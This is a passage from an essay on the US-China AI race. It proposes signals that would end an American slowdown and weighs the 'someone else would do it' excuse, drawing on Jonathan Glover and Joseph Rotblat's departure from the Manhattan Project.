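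A government should decide beforehand which signs would end its restraint. For an American slowdown, these might include Beijing pooling its labs' chips, a jump in China's supply of advanced chips, the theft of a leading model's weights, or a Chinese model that comes within two months of the best American one on an independent evaluator's tests. None of these signs is as clear as a nuclear explosion, so it would be wise to require more than one. Otherwise a single impressive release like Kimi K3 could end the policy. People who would profit from an alarm should not judge whether the signs have appeared.

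The signs also have to appear early enough to leave time to respond, and how early that is depends on how fast China could close the gap. A rival that knows the signs may try to hide them. But if China prefers a slower America to a faster one, publishing the list gives it a reason to avoid doing what would make America speed up.

A government that races because of China should also be able to name something it could learn about China that would make it slow down. Judging by the answers Qian got in Washington, few people there can. Groves never had to say what evidence about Germany would make him stop the Manhattan Project, and when such evidence came, the project continued for other purposes.

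### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

Even if China would build the same systems, it may be wrong for the United States to build them. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work. But somebody equally able will take the job if he turns it down, so he argues that refusing would achieve nothing.

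One answer is that people should avoid doing wrong themselves, whatever others do. Glover quotes Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to let them come through him. Glover finds this answer unsatisfying because he thinks results matter a great deal, and that someone concerned only with his own purity may neglect what happens to other people. He takes the excuse seriously if it is factually true.

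But he doubts that it is true as often as people think. Refusing or accepting can influence others, and the replacement may be slower, less able or less enthusiastic. A lab that stays in the race gives its rivals methods to copy and a reason to hurry, so it can't assume that the same things would happen without it.

Glover also shows how the excuse can fail when each person's contribution is tiny. A hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one person's meal. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody. Yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that a very small share of a harm still counts. If several AI companies each add a little to the risk of catastrophe, none can excuse itself by saying its own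 addition is too small to notice.

Full replacement is harder to answer, because a country that stops may not remove any harm. However, people who use the argument about China seldom believe in full replacement. They say that China would build the same systems anyway, but also that it would be terrible if China built them first. There is little reason to win if the result would be the same whoever builds the systems. If it does matter who builds them, then what the United States does affects the result, and it has to defend its choice by its consequences.

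That defence may be a good one. Rotblat joined the bomb project because he thought an Allied bomb would stop Hitler from using a German one, and few people would blame him. But this kind of justification holds only while the facts behind it remain true. Rotblat asked his colleagues, then and later, why they had stayed after the German threat had ended. He reports in *Rotblat Account* that the most common answer was scientific curiosity. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

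As far as historians have noticed, his own departure did not delay the bomb. It could not set an example either, because security officers made him promise not to discuss his reasons, and he told people that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In a narrow sense, the excuse that others would do the work anyway was true in his case. The effects of his refusal came later, when he could speak about it and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. Forty years after he left, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if the same situation arose.
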